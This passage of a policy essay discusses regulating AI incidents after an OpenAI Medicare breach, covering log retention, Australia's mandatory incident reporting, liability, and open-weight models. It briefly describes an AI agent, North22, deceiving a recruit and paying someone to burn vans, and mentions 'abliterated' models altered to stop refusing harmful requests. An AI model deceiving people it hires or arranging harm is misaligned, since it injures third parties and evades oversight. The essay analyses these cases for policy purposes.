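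Companies would have to keep their logs long enough for someone to use them. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find and record the Medicare breach, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days might never have found it. But a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, so a full log of its work could expose much of its user's private life to the company, hackers and any government able to demand it. To limit that risk, companies could keep conversations briefly and keep only records of payments, hires and messages to strangers for longer. Those records might connect North22 to Marek, but they might not show who had chosen the vans.

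The Australian government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that one is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The broader wording of the AI safety recommendation matters here because an agent can pay someone to burn a van without hacking anything.

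A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the eight weeks before that. It could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A proposed "failure to prevent" offence might counteract this by punishing companies that did not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

These duties would have little effect on open-weight models, because the developer can't recall a copy or see how people use it. Hollbeck and colleagues tested two "abliterated" models, which someone had altered so that they no longer refused harmful requests. Governments could instead place duties on hosting firms, such as checking customers' identities or preserving a disk when police ask. Requiring those firms to monitor what their customers' machines do would be much more intrusive, and many people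 run open-weight models so that no company sees their data.

Krook also proposes strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent, for both users and the workers an AI hires, where the risk is common knowledge. This might make people more cautious about strange jobs, but it could also convict a recruit who honestly believed his handler's story. Marek would have less reason to tell police how North22 deceived him if being deceived was no defence.
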